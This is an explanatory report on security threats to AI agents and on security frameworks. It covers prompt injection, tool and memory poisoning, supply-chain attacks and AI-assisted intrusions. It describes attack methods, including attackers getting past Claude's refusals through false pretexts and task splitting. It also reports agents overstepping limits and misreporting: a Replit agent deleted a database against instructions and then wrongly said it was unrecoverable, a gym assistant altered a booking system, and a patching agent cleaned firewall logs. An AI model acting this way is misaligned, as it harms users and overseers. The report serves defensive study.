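# Securing AI agents against AI-powered cyberattacks: the threats and the case for shared security frameworks

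## AI agents, AI-assisted attacks and security frameworks

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human supervision. A chatbot can explain how to get a refund, but an agent can look up the order, check whether the customer qualifies and send the money. This ability to act makes agents useful and also worth attacking. Attackers have started using AI too. Companies, governments and researchers have responded with many "security frameworks", a term that covers anything from a list of known attacks to an agreement on who reports an incident to whom.

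AI agents are quickly gaining the ability to act on other systems. *How are AI Agents used?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, analysed 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that act on other systems, rather than reading files or analysing data, rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads over 16 months. The number of published tool servers that can make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. These figures cover only public tools, and downloads are weak evidence of what a company's agents do in practice, but the shift towards action is large.

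### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or move money. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, use the word "harness" for the software layer that supplies what the model lacks. The harness runs a loop that starts by assembling the context, which is all the text the model receives for one call, including the company's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and notes from earlier work. The model then produces an output. If the output includes a request for an action, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the task ends or a limit stops the loop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists this loop as one of four necessary elements, along with a tool interface, context management,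 and control mechanisms such as limits and verification.

Tools are the programs and services an agent can call. A connector is software that links the agent to an outside service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets any compatible agent use the same connector. Memory is whatever the harness saves and later puts back into the context, such as a conversation history or a file of notes. A false statement saved to memory can therefore affect tasks long after the original conversation.

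Permissions determine which actions run automatically, which need a person's approval and which the harness blocks. Gertler and colleagues separate them from the sandbox, the technical boundary around the files, networks and processes the agent can reach, because the two fail independently. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete the wrong records in its own workspace, and a strict approval policy does not contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. Standing instructions differ from both because nothing enforces them. The model will usually follow an instruction such as "never refund more than $200", but a company can enforce that limit by building it into the payment software.

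Logs record the model's calls, the tool calls and their results, but they can be hard to keep well. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, notes that agents produce very large and repetitive logs, and that tools may run outside the boundary of the monitoring system. In one of its scenarios, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because it has broad write access. The agencies advise operators to run agents in environments where they cannot write to logs.

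The harness also affects how capable an agent is. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 2% of a set of mobile programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. The ratio is rough because the test had only 50 tasks, of which the model completed one in the first harness and six in the second. Still, a security assessment of a model alone leaves out much of what a company will be running.

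### Why a model's output works as a command

In a conventional program, the programmer fixes the possible operations in advance and the user's data passes through them, so an attacker who cannot change the code has to find a mistake in it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) explains that in an agent, the model's output "is itself a control signal". The model produces a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a refund tool, an order number and an amount. The harness parses this text, checks it against the permissions, attaches the necessary credential and runs the resulting command. Everything in the context can influence the model's output, including text from strangers, so a person who can place words there may be able to choose the command without touching any code. Security researchers call this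 prompt injection.

Securing an agent also depends heavily on ordinary software security, as the flaws reported in OpenClaw show. OpenClaw is a widely used open-source agent that connects a model to a computer's command line, browser and messaging services. Suwansathit and colleagues classified the 470 security advisories that researchers filed against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Only 11 concerned the model's context, while 121 concerned the component that passes messages between the other parts. Another 119 concerned the connections to messaging platforms, often because the software identified senders by a name or field they could change. A further 77 concerned the command filter, which judged commands by their wording and let forbidden ones through if an attacker wrote them slightly differently. The count of 11 probably understates the problem of prompt injection, because advisories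 cover only the bugs that people found and filed, and prompt injection is a weakness of models generally.

If an output is a command, the damage depends on what the command can reach. Least privilege limits that damage by giving a person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two everyday violations, a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In another of their examples, a customer-support agent checks its permissions once, at start-up, and relies on the stored result afterwards. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component then uses functions that should have required a fresh check for each request, and moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which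 someone with few rights gets a trusted program with many rights to act for them.

Least privilege does not prevent misuse of the permissions an agent needs for its job. For example, an agent that handles refunds must be able to issue them, and some fraudulent refunds will fall within its permissions.

### A refund agent with six suppliers

A hypothetical online retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. It wrote the harness itself and buys everything else from six companies. What each company can see and control would depend on the contracts, but the following arrangement is typical.

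| Supplier | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The full context of each call, including the customer's message, and the model's output | The model version, its own safety filters, the retailer's account |
| Cloud host | Machines, network connections and traffic volumes, but usually not what the data means | Isolation between machines, network rules, shutdown |
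| Customer database | Each query and the credential that came with it | Which records that credential can read or change |
| Payment connector | The amount, the order number and the destination card | Refund limits, allowed destinations, holds on payments |
| Identity service | Which program asked for a credential, and when | The scope, expiry and withdrawal of credentials |
| Monitoring service | Whatever records the retailer and the other suppliers send it | Alerts, and blocking only where the retailer has set that up |

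Now suppose a customer attaches a receipt with a line of white text on a white background, stating that company policy for damaged goods is to refund $900 to a card the customer has not used before. The harness puts the receipt into the context, and the model outputs a request for that refund. The database company sees a normal lookup, the identity service has issued a valid credential to the right agent, and the payment company receives a well-formed request with that credential. The model provider has the hidden line in its records but no particular reason to look for it among millions of calls. In a similar procurement scenario, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners observe that the audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted agent's identity, which delays detection.

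Only the retailer can reconstruct the whole sequence of events, and only if its harness keeps good logs. But the simplest fix would come from a supplier. If the payment connector sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, this attack fails whatever the model outputs. This works only if someone knows the rule is needed and turns it on.

### Three situations that people confuse

An attacker can use AI against ordinary software. In the retailer's case, a criminal might use a model to find a flaw in the web shop's code and write a program that exploits it, without involving the refund agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports in a separate notice that malicious actors already build AI models into their workflows to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tools. The defences are familiar, such as finding and patching flaws, but defenders may have less time to carry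 them out.

A person can also attack an agent without using AI. The customer with the doctored receipt needs only a text editor. Whether such an attack succeeds depends on the agent's design: which text reaches the model, what the agent may do, and which rules are enforced outside the model.

An attacker can also use AI against an agent. A model could write a thousand different receipts, submit them through a thousand accounts, and revise the wording based on which ones produced a refund. The weakness is the same as in the manual attack, but the attacker can now search for it with little effort, so a defence that fails once in a thousand attempts is no longer good enough. Both this attack and the one on the web shop's code are "AI-assisted attacks", because AI does part of the attacker's work.

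This distinction affects the choice of remedy. A better tool for finding software flaws protects the web shop but leaves the refund agent just as exposed to a misleading receipt, while tighter permissions for the agent do not protect an unpatched server.

AI agents can cause harm without an attacker. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cyber defence (CISA), calls this type of event an "SI control incident" when the agent's actions are significant, breach the operator's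 controls, and were not directed by the operator or an adversary. An investigator may not be able to tell from the logs at first whether an attacker was involved, which is one reason incident reporting tends to cover both kinds of event.

### Why US documents say "super intelligence"

The "SI" in that phrase stands for "super intelligence" and means AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to use the new term in their publications and correspondence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the White House as saying that the phrase "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The order adopts the existing statutory definition of AI and leaves earlier laws, regulations and contracts unchanged, according to the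 law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). An "SI agent" in a US document is therefore an AI agent of any ability, although the AI industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human beings.

The change has left both "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" in use. NIST's *Super intelligence* page refers to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order from June 2026, uses the old term. Giella found both terms on federal departments' websites. California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

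### What a security framework can require

A security framework can be any of five quite different things.

A threat list names and sorts the ways an attack can happen. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend two, from the OWASP GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS, to organisations planning to deploy an agent. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft list focused on attacks on agents, and it is taking comments until 18 December. These lists impose no requirements, and nobody checks whether a company has used them, but one would help the retailer anticipate the doctored receipt before a customer tries it.

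A catalogue of controls lists protective measures, such as limiting a permission or keeping a log. In August 2025, NIST (2025) began work on "overlays" for AI, which adapt its general catalogue to particular uses. A catalogue can include almost any measure, but a company has to follow it only if a law, contract or regulator requires it to. Otherwise, the company checks its own compliance. For banks, however, the OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating the use of AI, including risks from outside vendors. Unlike the retailer, a bank with the same refund agent could face an examiner's questions about all six suppliers.

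A technical interface standard, such as MCP, specifies how products exchange messages. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes an industry-led effort to foster more of these standards. Compliance checking is largely mechanical, since software that departs from the format tends not to work with other products. A standard can require each request to carry proof of which agent is acting and for whom, but the $900 request would still pass because the standard cannot establish that the refund was justified.

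A reporting agreement specifies who tells whom about an incident, and how soon. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* presents one such proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The proposal comes from a Linux Foundation project whose partners include cloud, security and software companies. SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses (events in which a safeguard failed but no serious harm followed), warn the parties affected and turn recurring failures into shared controls. Members can promise to report incidents, but outsiders have great difficulty checking whether they do, because an unreported incident leaves little to find.

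In a certification scheme, an assessor tests a product or company against fixed requirements and issues a certificate. The retailer will know this from payment cards, where the card networks require merchants to meet a common security standard and outside assessors audit many of the largest. This is the most demanding of the five checks because someone outside the company examines the evidence. It is particularly difficult for agents because the certificate describes the configuration the assessor saw, and Gertler and colleagues note that a harness can change between releases, between runs and, where agents edit their own tools, even during a run.

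An article in the National Law Review describes how NIST's voluntary standards usually gain force: industry adopts them, customers come to expect them, regulators write them into their rules, and lawyers cite them in negligence suits as the standard of care. This process takes years, and companies are already deploying agents without waiting for it. The same article cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 14.4% of organisations reported that their agents go live with full security approval.

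### Four proposed answers

The Open Secure AI Alliance argues for open defences that vendors build together and that any organisation can inspect, adapt and run on its own machines.

Most of the organisations that answered NIST's request for advice on agent security, including Amazon and Microsoft, would prefer NIST to add agent-specific parts to its existing standards rather than build a new regime, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

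The US government's June order favours giving selected defenders a head start. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release.

Some researchers want to change how agents are built. *SafeHarness* (2026), for example, puts defences inside the agent's harness, where a suspicious input can lead to stricter checks on later actions.

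## The main categories of threat to a deployed agent

How an attack gets into the retailer's agent determines which of these answers would help. It might come in through text the model reads, a stolen credential, a stranger's software package, or an employee who approves requests without checking them. The best-known catalogue of these routes is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) compiled with more than 100 contributors. OWASP is a non-profit foundation, and many programmers learned about common web flaws from its earlier lists. The entries in the agent list run from ASI01 to ASI10.

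### Injected instructions

Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. The harness marks which parts come from the company, the user and the tools, and developers train models to give the company's instructions priority. But these marks are part of the same input, and the training creates only a tendency, which sometimes fails.

In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the chat. A customer might tell the refund agent that he is a store manager authorising an exception. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction into something the agent will read while working. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, lists web pages, documents, emails, files and tool responses as carriers. Indirect injection is harder to guard against because the attacker doesn't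 need an account and the person using the agent may be honest.

Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, in which someone gets a model to break its safety rules, for instance by explaining how to make a weapon. A $900 refund breaks no safety rule, and issuing refunds is the agent's job, so training the model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop an injected request for one.

The attack also doesn't depend on the white text in the doctored receipt, because a visible instruction would influence the model just as well. White text hides the instruction from the retailer's staff, but nobody there reads most receipts. Stripping out invisible text is easy and worth doing, but it won't stop attacks that use visible text.

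Baek and colleagues separate three levels of attack success that people often treat as one. In "model compromise", the injected text changes what the model writes, so the agent might tell the customer that a special policy covers damaged goods. In "agent compromise", it changes the agent's plan or chosen action, and the model requests the $900 refund. In "system impact", the attack changes something outside the agent, and the refund is paid. A payment limit can prevent system impact even when the attack has succeeded at the first two levels. The distinction also matters when reading research, because a published "attack success rate" may refer to any of the three.

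OWASP's example of this category is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker would send an employee an email containing instructions written for the model. When the employee asked Copilot an unrelated question, it could retrieve that email as background material and follow the instructions, sending internal data to the attacker. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide by the security vendor Cycode, calls this a "zero-click" attack, meaning that the victim doesn't have to open a link or attachment. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers.

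### Legitimate tools put to the wrong use

An agent can do harm by combining tools that each work as intended. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) calls this "capability chaining" and gives the example of one tool that reads files and another that sends email. Neither is dangerous alone, but together they can send a private file to a stranger.

The refund agent has such a pair, because it can look up orders and write to customers. An attacker could hide an instruction telling it to find everyone who bought a certain watch and include their addresses in its reply. The database would receive only permitted queries, and the email service would receive what looked like a normal message to a customer. To catch this, the retailer would have to check where the data in the message came from, as well as whether the agent is allowed to send messages.

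Acharya and Gupta describe an attack called Log-to-Leak, in which a malicious tool gets the agent to send sensitive data to a logging service that the attacker can read. Logging looks like good practice, so little about the request would lead the model to refuse or a human reviewer to object.

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem with GitHub's official MCP connector, which lets an agent work with code stored on GitHub. The researchers posted an issue (a public bug report) in a project anyone could write to. When the project's owner asked an agent to review open issues, the agent read the researchers' post, fetched information from the owner's private projects and published it in the public one. The connector carried out the agent's requests using access the owner had granted.

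### Stolen and excessive permissions

An agent uses credentials to show a service what it is allowed to do. These are usually tokens, strings of characters that the service accepts in place of a password. Anyone who copies a token can use it until it expires. The agent may also have more access than it needs, and an attacker can exploit that access without stealing a token by manipulating the agent.

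Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) describes how agents accumulate more access than they need. An agent might store an administrator's key to install a patch, and an ordinary user could later ask it to use that key for something else. Companies also let agents work under an employee's login, so the logs don't show whether the employee or the agent acted. Auth0 sells identity services, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the examples are realistic. If the refund agent used the finance manager's login, its limit might be $50,000 instead of $200, and the logs would record its refunds under the manager's name.

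OWASP recommends "least agency", which goes beyond least privilege by also limiting the decisions an agent can make alone. In Auth0's example, a person may delete a team member with one click, while an agent with the same permission must ask for approval each time. The reasoning is that an agent acts faster than a person and is easier to mislead.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames North Korea. The attack involved stolen permissions and one of Binance's own AI tools. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the sequence of events, based on the report Binance published on 3 November.

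The attack began in June, when an engineer who deployed Binance's wallet software clicked on a malicious search ad and installed a fake version of Homebrew, a common tool for installing programs on a Mac. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then, the attackers had learned what work the engineer and several colleagues did.

In September, someone posing as a project director approached another Binance engineer through a genuine job site. A fake HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos to build trust. Near the end of the next interview, the engineer downloaded an "assignment" onto a work computer. Its code installed malware that the computer's security software didn't recognise.

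On 20 October the attackers used the candidate's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it they compromised the computers of the deployment engineer and a wallet software engineer. The deployment engineer's computer held a token for deploying containers (packaged programs) on Binance's systems. On 29 October the attackers logged on to the wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container and ran a script. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, they took 233 million XRP and large amounts of two other cryptocurrencies from Binance's wallets.

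Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks that only the AI step in the Binance hack was new. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other parts: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he says. He thinks security experts have spent years asking what attackers can do with AI and have paid little attention to what attackers can do with a victim's AI.

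Segal is right that these are old techniques, but the attackers may still have used a model for some of them, such as writing the recruiter's messages. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, emphasizes the attackers' use of AI more. He told the Oxford Union that AI is helping the people behind such thefts, according to *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026).

The AI step also resembles older attacks. Intruders have long turned companies' remote-management and software-deployment systems against them, because those systems already reach many machines. Muncaster doesn't explain how the AI tool opened the way to the two computers. The attackers may have injected instructions into it, in which case Binance had a problem with what the tool read. Or they may have used it as the job candidate was entitled to, which would mean the tool gave one engineer too much power over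 colleagues' machines. Binance says it has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which is consistent with either explanation.

The retailer faces a similar risk from inside. An attacker who took over a customer-service worker's computer could pose as that worker and ask the refund agent for refunds, without hiding any text in a receipt. The agent would need its own limits on what a colleague can request.

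Segal's main advice is to run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, never on a work computer. He also notes that an employee who suspects a fake interview has a reason to stay quiet, since reporting it means admitting to job hunting on a company laptop. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports, though he has no information that silence played a part at Binance.

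### Poisoned memory

An attacker can also plant a false entry in the agent's memory and exploit it later. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes on customers. An attacker chats with it, asks for nothing, and gets it to record that the account belongs to a trusted reseller whose refunds need no receipt. A month later the attacker requests a refund, and the agent finds the note among its own records. If the agent also keeps general notes about store policy, a single false entry could affect every customer.

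In February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a memory attack on Google's Gemini. He gave it a document with hidden instructions to save false facts about the user once the user typed an ordinary word such as "yes". Waiting for the user's reply helped the attack get around a safeguard against documents triggering actions directly. Gemini then stored the claim that Rehberger was 102 years old. Google rated the risk as low, and Gemini displayed a notice that it had saved something, so an attentive user could have deleted the entry.

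Many experiments would miss this kind of attack because they end too soon. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that had released code, data or other materials, and found less coverage of attacks that persist from one session to the next. One exception is AgentLAB, a set of 644 attack cases, which plants the false memory in one phase and later tests whether the agent acts on it.

Cleaning up is difficult too, because agents often summarise and rewrite their notes. A false statement can end up in a new note with no trace of its source, and deleting the original entry would then leave the copies in place. To undo the damage, the retailer would need a record of each note's source and an earlier version of the memory to restore.

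### Compromised connectors, packages and skills

The retailer's agent depends on software that other people write and update. Some of the risks are familiar, such as a criminal hijacking a programmer's account or publishing a package under a name that resembles a popular one. Agents add another risk, because the text that describes a tool can be as dangerous as its code.

An agent learns what a connector does from a description that the connector supplies, which goes into the context alongside the descriptions of all the other tools. Acharya and Gupta describe a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a tool that offered a "fact of the day" could extract a user's entire WhatsApp history. The malicious text was in the tool's description, and the agent had access to WhatsApp through a separate, legitimate connector. In the same way, a currency converter added to the refund agent could change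 how the agent uses the payment connector.

Reviewing a connector before installing it doesn't fully solve this, because the description can change afterwards. Security researchers call such a change a "rug pull". The retailer could record the approved description and block the connector if the text changes, but someone would then have to review every legitimate update. A malicious server may also offer a tool with the same name as a trusted one and receive requests meant for the trusted tool.

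Stronger models are not necessarily safer against poisoned tool descriptions. In MCPTox, a test based on 45 real connector servers, these attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. Acharya and Gupta attribute the high rate to such models' skill at following instructions, which also makes them useful.

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a new task. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, loads skills from a public registry and treats their contents as trusted instructions. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one malicious skill that led the agent to install malware in two stages. The skill acted through the model's context, so it never triggered OpenClaw's command filter. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 28 advisories about plugins and skills, 6% of the total.

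The Amazon Q incident of July 2025 began with an ordinary software compromise. An attacker got a change accepted into the public code of Amazon's coding assistant, which had more than 950,000 installs according to Cycode. The change added a prompt telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped it in an official release. The company later said that a syntax error had kept the attacker's code from running, which may have protected users more than any of the safeguards did.

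### Unsafe code execution

Many agents write and run short programs, because a program is often the easiest way to do a calculation or convert a file. The retailer might let its agent do this to add up the items in a customer's spreadsheet. An attacker who can influence the program, for instance through text in the spreadsheet, can try to make it do something else. If the program runs on the same machine as the payment credentials, it may be able to read them.

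OpenClaw's command filter shows why it is hard to allow only safe commands. The filter judged commands by their wording, but operating systems accept many spellings of the same command, so a fix for one spelling did not cover others.

Attackers can also combine flaws that are less serious on their own. Suwansathit and colleagues found three weaknesses in OpenClaw, each rated moderate or high, that together let an attacker go from a model's tool call to running code on the user's machine without logging in. A team fixing flaws in order of severity might have left some of these for later.

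A properly configured sandbox limits the damage. But OpenClaw left isolation to the underlying container software, so the strength of the isolation depended on how each user had configured that software. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 39 advisories about this isolation boundary.

### Messages between agents and failures that spread

The retailer may eventually divide the work among several agents: one to read requests, one to check for fraud and one to issue payments. The payment agent would then act on messages from the others. Auth0 warns of an "internal trust" trap, in which an agent with broad powers carries out a request because it came from inside the company. An attacker who fools the agent that reads requests could use it to give orders to the payment agent.

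Messages between agents are vulnerable even if every agent is working correctly. Baek and colleagues describe an experiment called AiTM ("agent in the middle"), in which the attacker intercepts and changes these messages. In one test, three agents worked in a chain on multiple-choice questions, and the attacker changed their messages to make them give particular wrong answers. Chains proved especially vulnerable to AiTM. But in another experiment, MAMA, where one agent tried to extract private data from another, chains were among the arrangements that leaked least. The retailer therefore can't choose one layout that is safest against every attack. The AiTM test also involved changing exam answers, so it doesn't show that the same attack could cause an unauthorised payment.

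OpenClaw's record contains only one advisory about communication between agents. Suwansathit and colleagues put this down to how new the feature is.

Failures can spread between agents without an attacker. Suppose the fraud-checking agent misreads a supplier's email and records that a popular kettle has been recalled. The payment agent starts refunding every kettle, a stock agent cancels the next delivery, and a messaging agent writes to thousands of customers. Each agent acts sensibly on the information it received, and all of this may happen before a person could finish reading the original email.

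Agent Smith, a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues included in Baek and colleagues' review, simulated up to a million agents chatting in random pairs. One specially altered image, placed in one agent's memory, passed from agent to agent until almost all of them were behaving harmfully. The conditions favoured the attacker, who had full access to the model's internals, and every agent ran the same small model. Real companies' agents are more varied, although many run on the same few models.

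### People who trust the agent too much

The retailer might require a person to approve every refund above $200, but this helps only if that person has reliable information. If the approval screen shows the agent's summary, and the agent took its facts from the doctored receipt, the employee will read that the receipt is valid and that policy allows a refund to another card. After seeing a few hundred correct summaries, most people would approve the refund.

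An attacker can also wear down the people who oversee an agent. Baek and colleagues note that too many alerts and approval requests can overwhelm them. An employee with a thousand small claims to review, for example, has a few seconds for each.

This kind of failure is also hard to investigate. Auth0 points out that the employee performs the last recorded action, so the logs show a legitimate decision by an authorised person. It recommends moving the approval out of the chat and onto a standard screen that the AI didn't write. The refund screen could take the order total and the original card number directly from the payment company.

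A well-known case of misplaced trust involved no attacker. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted his live database despite instructions not to change anything, then told him the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded, but someone who believed the agent might have given up on the data.

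### Three ways to classify the same attack

OWASP's list ranks ten risks for people who build and defend agents. NIST's draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026, SP 2400-102), is closer to a reference work. It arranges attacks in a hierarchy that covers the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft focuses on attacks on agents, and NIST has added a separate index for them. NIST aims to provide a common vocabulary that later standards can use.

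Baek and colleagues sort 32 families of threats using four sets of labels, written T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩, and a threat can have several labels in each set. S is the part of the system affected, such as memory or tools. B is the boundary through which the attack enters or spreads, such as the one between an agent and a tool. P is the security property the attack violates, such as confidentiality. A is the architecture in which researchers have tested the attack, such as a single agent or a chain.

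The table compares the three and classifies the doctored receipt under each. The NIST entry uses terms from the March edition by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), part of the series the draft builds on.

| | OWASP Top 10 | NIST draft SP 2400-102 | Baek and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | A ranked risk | A class of attack within a hierarchy | A threat with four sets of labels |
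| Main use | Checking a design for gaps | Giving standards and guidance consistent terms | Comparing experiments and finding untested areas |
| The doctored receipt | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) and Tool Misuse (ASI02) | Indirect prompt injection, at the deployment stage, by an attacker who controls a document the model reads and seeks to violate integrity | S: reasoning and planning, action and tools. B: agent–environment. P: goal integrity, action and authorization integrity. A: single agent |

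Some of these labels depend on the agent's design. If the refund agent used a separate tool to read attachments, the boundary under Baek and colleagues' scheme would be agent–tool. The "single agent" label is also approximate, because A records where researchers have tested an attack and the receipt example is hypothetical. The closest real test is AgentDojo, in which researchers hid instructions in the data that tools returned to a single agent.

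One attack often falls into several categories because the categories describe different parts of it. Prompt injection is a way in, tool misuse is a means, and leaked data is a result. An attack needs all three, so its label depends on which part the person classifying it considers most important. For example, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) puts Amazon Q under tool misuse and the GitHub case under supply chain. Classified by route of entry, Amazon Q would fall under supply chain, because its malicious prompt arrived in a compromised software release, and the GitHub case would fall under tool misuse, because the attack used an uncompromised connector. OWASP's choices are defensible, but a count of incidents by category would depend heavily on them.

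The order of events in an attack also matters, but neither OWASP's list nor Baek and colleagues' labels record it. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore use a "kill chain", a sequence of six stages that an attack passes through: initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. A defender can ask at each stage what would have stopped the attack. The researchers took five of the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of intrusion techniques, and added context manipulation because they found no equivalent there.

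### Old problems in a new place

Most of OWASP's entries closely resemble threats in ordinary computer security. The cases in the table below come from Sotiropoulos and colleagues' announcement of the list.

| OWASP entry | Case named | Older relative |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | EchoLeak | SQL injection, in part |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Amazon Q | The confused deputy |
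| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | None | Stolen passwords and shared accounts |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP | Tampered software packages |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | AutoGPT | Command injection |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Gemini memory | Malicious text stored in a website's database |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | None | Forged or altered network messages |
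| ASI08 Cascading Failures | None | Chain-reaction outages |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | None | Phishing |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Replit | A dishonest employee, loosely |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that the risks are not theoretical, but their announcement names no incident for four of the ten. One of those four is stolen permissions, and the Binance theft has since become a very large example of it. The evidence for attacks on messages between agents and for cascading failures is still mostly experimental.

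Security teams already know much of what to do about the older problems. Tokens should expire quickly, packages should be signed, programs should run in isolation, and services should verify who sent a message. Agents make these measures more urgent and sometimes harder to apply, but the measures need little change.

Prompt injection is the main exception, despite its resemblance to SQL injection. In that older attack, someone types part of a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, and the refund agent has to read the customer's receipt to do its job.

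## How attackers use AI and how much it changes

A criminal who wants the retailer's customer database has to learn what systems the company runs, find a weakness in one of them, get in, steal passwords or tokens, reach the machine that holds the database, and copy the data. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work with the help of scanners and scripts. AI models can now do every step, and investigators have documented several intrusions in which a model did most of the steps. Most of these attacks exploit ordinary software and credentials, so they also threaten companies that don't run agents.

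### From research on the target to stolen data

The fullest account of a hostile campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

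Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work, based on the volume and rhythm of the requests, which peaked at several per second, faster than anyone could type. But that percentage measures effort, and people still made the most important decisions: which organisations to attack, when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and what to take.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around the training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate on their own, such as checking whether a password worked.

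The first stage was research. Once a person had entered a target, Claude catalogued its systems and looked for likely weak points, working on several targets at once. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the victim's entire internal network and picked out the databases and other valuable systems.

The next step was to find a weakness and get in. In Anthropic's worked example, Claude scanned the target, found a flaw, wrote a program to exploit it and confirmed that the program worked. A person read the findings and approved the attack, and Claude then broke in and began exploring. The sequence took Claude one to four hours and the person two to ten minutes.

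Writing attack software is also the most common use of AI in the less elaborate cases. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the results by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the account holders used AI at every stage of an attack and that 67.3% of them used it to produce malware or other offensive tools.

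To get further into the victims' networks, Claude extracted credentials from their systems, tried them on internal services and recorded what each one opened. The human operators reviewed the credentials and approved access to particularly sensitive systems. With that approval, Claude moved from system to system. It kept detailed notes so the operators could pause for days and resume. The operators also appear to have handed some of their access to other teams.

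In May 2026, the security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion that began at a publicly reachable Marimo notebook, a programming tool that runs in a web browser. According to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, the attacker took two cloud credentials from the machine, used them to fetch a key to another system and copied a database, all in under an hour. Sysdig said an AI agent led everything after the initial break-in.

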